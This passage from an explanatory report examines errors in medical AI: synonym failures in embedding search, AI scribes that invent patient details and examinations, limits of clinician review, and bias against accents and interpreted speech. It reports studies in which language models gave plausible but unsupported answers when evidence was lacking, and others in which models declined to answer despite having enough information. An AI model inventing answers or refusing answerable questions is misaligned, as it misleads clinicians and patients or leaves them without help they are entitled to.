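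Swap tests are especially useful for finding missed synonyms. A tester who searches for "stroke" and then for "cerebrovascular accident" can see that the results differ without knowing what the record contains, whereas a doctor who searches only for "stroke" can't tell that a note is missing. Hospitals could run these tests on their own records along with the local tests of search quality described earlier. There is good evidence that swap tests reveal weaknesses, but no evidence in this report that hospitals using them make fewer clinical errors.

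#### Letting the system decline

The 9.66% figure comes from Noori, whose candidate list contained only concepts from the training notes. When the correct concept was not on that list, any suggestion had to be wrong. The usual remedy is to reject matches below a similarity cut-off, but this fails when the wrong match is also very similar. *When Retrieval Hurts* concludes that no similarity cut-off could have protected its X-ray system, and recommends checking whether the two matched images appear to show the same disease.

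Language models do not reliably judge when to decline to answer. In *ReMedQA*, accuracy fell most when the right answer was "None of the provided options". *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a general test of retrieval-augmented generation, found that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. It also found that a large Qwen3 model declined 12% of the time despite having enough information, and that smaller models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tended to decline too often. Developers who want fewer invented answers may therefore have to accept more unnecessary refusals.

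#### How much review can do

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies in Ontario manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. The audit raises doubts about both conditions. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and had no minimum, so a product could score zero on it and still win approval. Doctors had guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had reviewed them.

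Requiring review does not guarantee it either. Fortune (2025) reports that an AI tool in the UK's health service produced false diagnoses for a patient. Clinicians were supposed to check the tool's output before it entered the record, but the practice apparently failed to correct the errors.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as software improves. Maulin Shah, an executive at the US hospital group Providence, gave The Verge the example of software that turns "ASA 325 mg qd" into an instruction to take aspirin every day. He argues that after enough correct translations, a doctor stops reading them and would miss one where the software mistook "ASA" for an anaesthesia score.

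One way to save attention is to focus on the riskiest parts of a note. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one serious error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient details, and physical examinations that never took place. But the error rate depends heavily on how the notes are reviewed. On a sample of the notes, it ranged from 28% to 97% as Fox and colleagues changed the review instructions and the AI models that did the reviewing. If a hospital compares two products by their published error rates, the difference may come from how the notes were reviewed.

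### Can a strong model make up for a weak search?

The main argument against worrying about embedding errors is that a strong language model can compensate for them. For example, it can add the synonym "cerebrovascular accident" to a query about stroke, and it may answer correctly even if the search fails.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first part. They had a model reason about the question to write a better search query, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. On 2,374 exam questions, this improved average accuracy over ordinary retrieval for all nine language models they tested. They did not report a separate result for synonyms. Their result is still better than that of Wang and colleagues, who in 2018 expanded queries with the nearest word embeddings and found no improvement.

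The improved system helped weaker models most and did not help the two strongest, compared with using no search. The small Llama 3.1 gained 5.0 points on published clinical cases.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Retrieved passages lowered the quality score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The larger model could already answer most of the questions without the passages, so they mainly interfered with its answers. But the assistant has to use a small model because it runs on a local device, and that model relies on the search for specific clinical details.

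So a strong model can often recover when the question is about medicine in general. But it can't use general knowledge to fill in a missing detail about a patient, such as an allergy or an old stroke. For questions about patient records, the most useful thing it can do is search again with different wording, as in *EHR-RAG*. Each extra query takes time and computing power, and the approach works only if one of the new queries matches what the doctor wrote.

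### Patients who use different words

Several earlier results suggest that embeddings work less well for some patients than for others. SapBERT handled researchers' names for diseases much better than patients' phrases about side effects, and a biomedical model trained on English did poorly on Spanish case reports.

Everyday language does not always make a search worse. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the retrieved passages supported 53.6% of the facts needed to answer patients' own questions, but only 27.8% of those needed for exam-style cases in technical language. The exam cases were probably harder for other reasons, since each describes a whole patient without giving the diagnosis. The comparison shows that a question's complexity can matter more than its vocabulary.

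With scribes, the problem can begin before any text exists. Patients told Healthwatch England that they worried about errors if they had a regional accent, a communication disability or a first language other than English. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI-generated notes did not reflect what they meant. These are individual accounts and do not show how error rates differ between groups. Ontario's buyers could not have known these differences either, because they required vendors to describe how they controlled bias but not to supply test results.

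Interpreters add another step at which meaning can change. In simulated consultations in English and Spanish, Rabotin (2026) found that AI scribes carried interpreters' errors into the clinical notes. A doctor who does not speak Spanish would be unlikely to notice these errors, because the note would match what the interpreter said.

Healthwatch England also heard from several patients who found errors their clinicians had missed. One was a health professional who recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary. A patient without medical training is less likely to spot such an error, and one who reads little English may not be able to check the summary at all.
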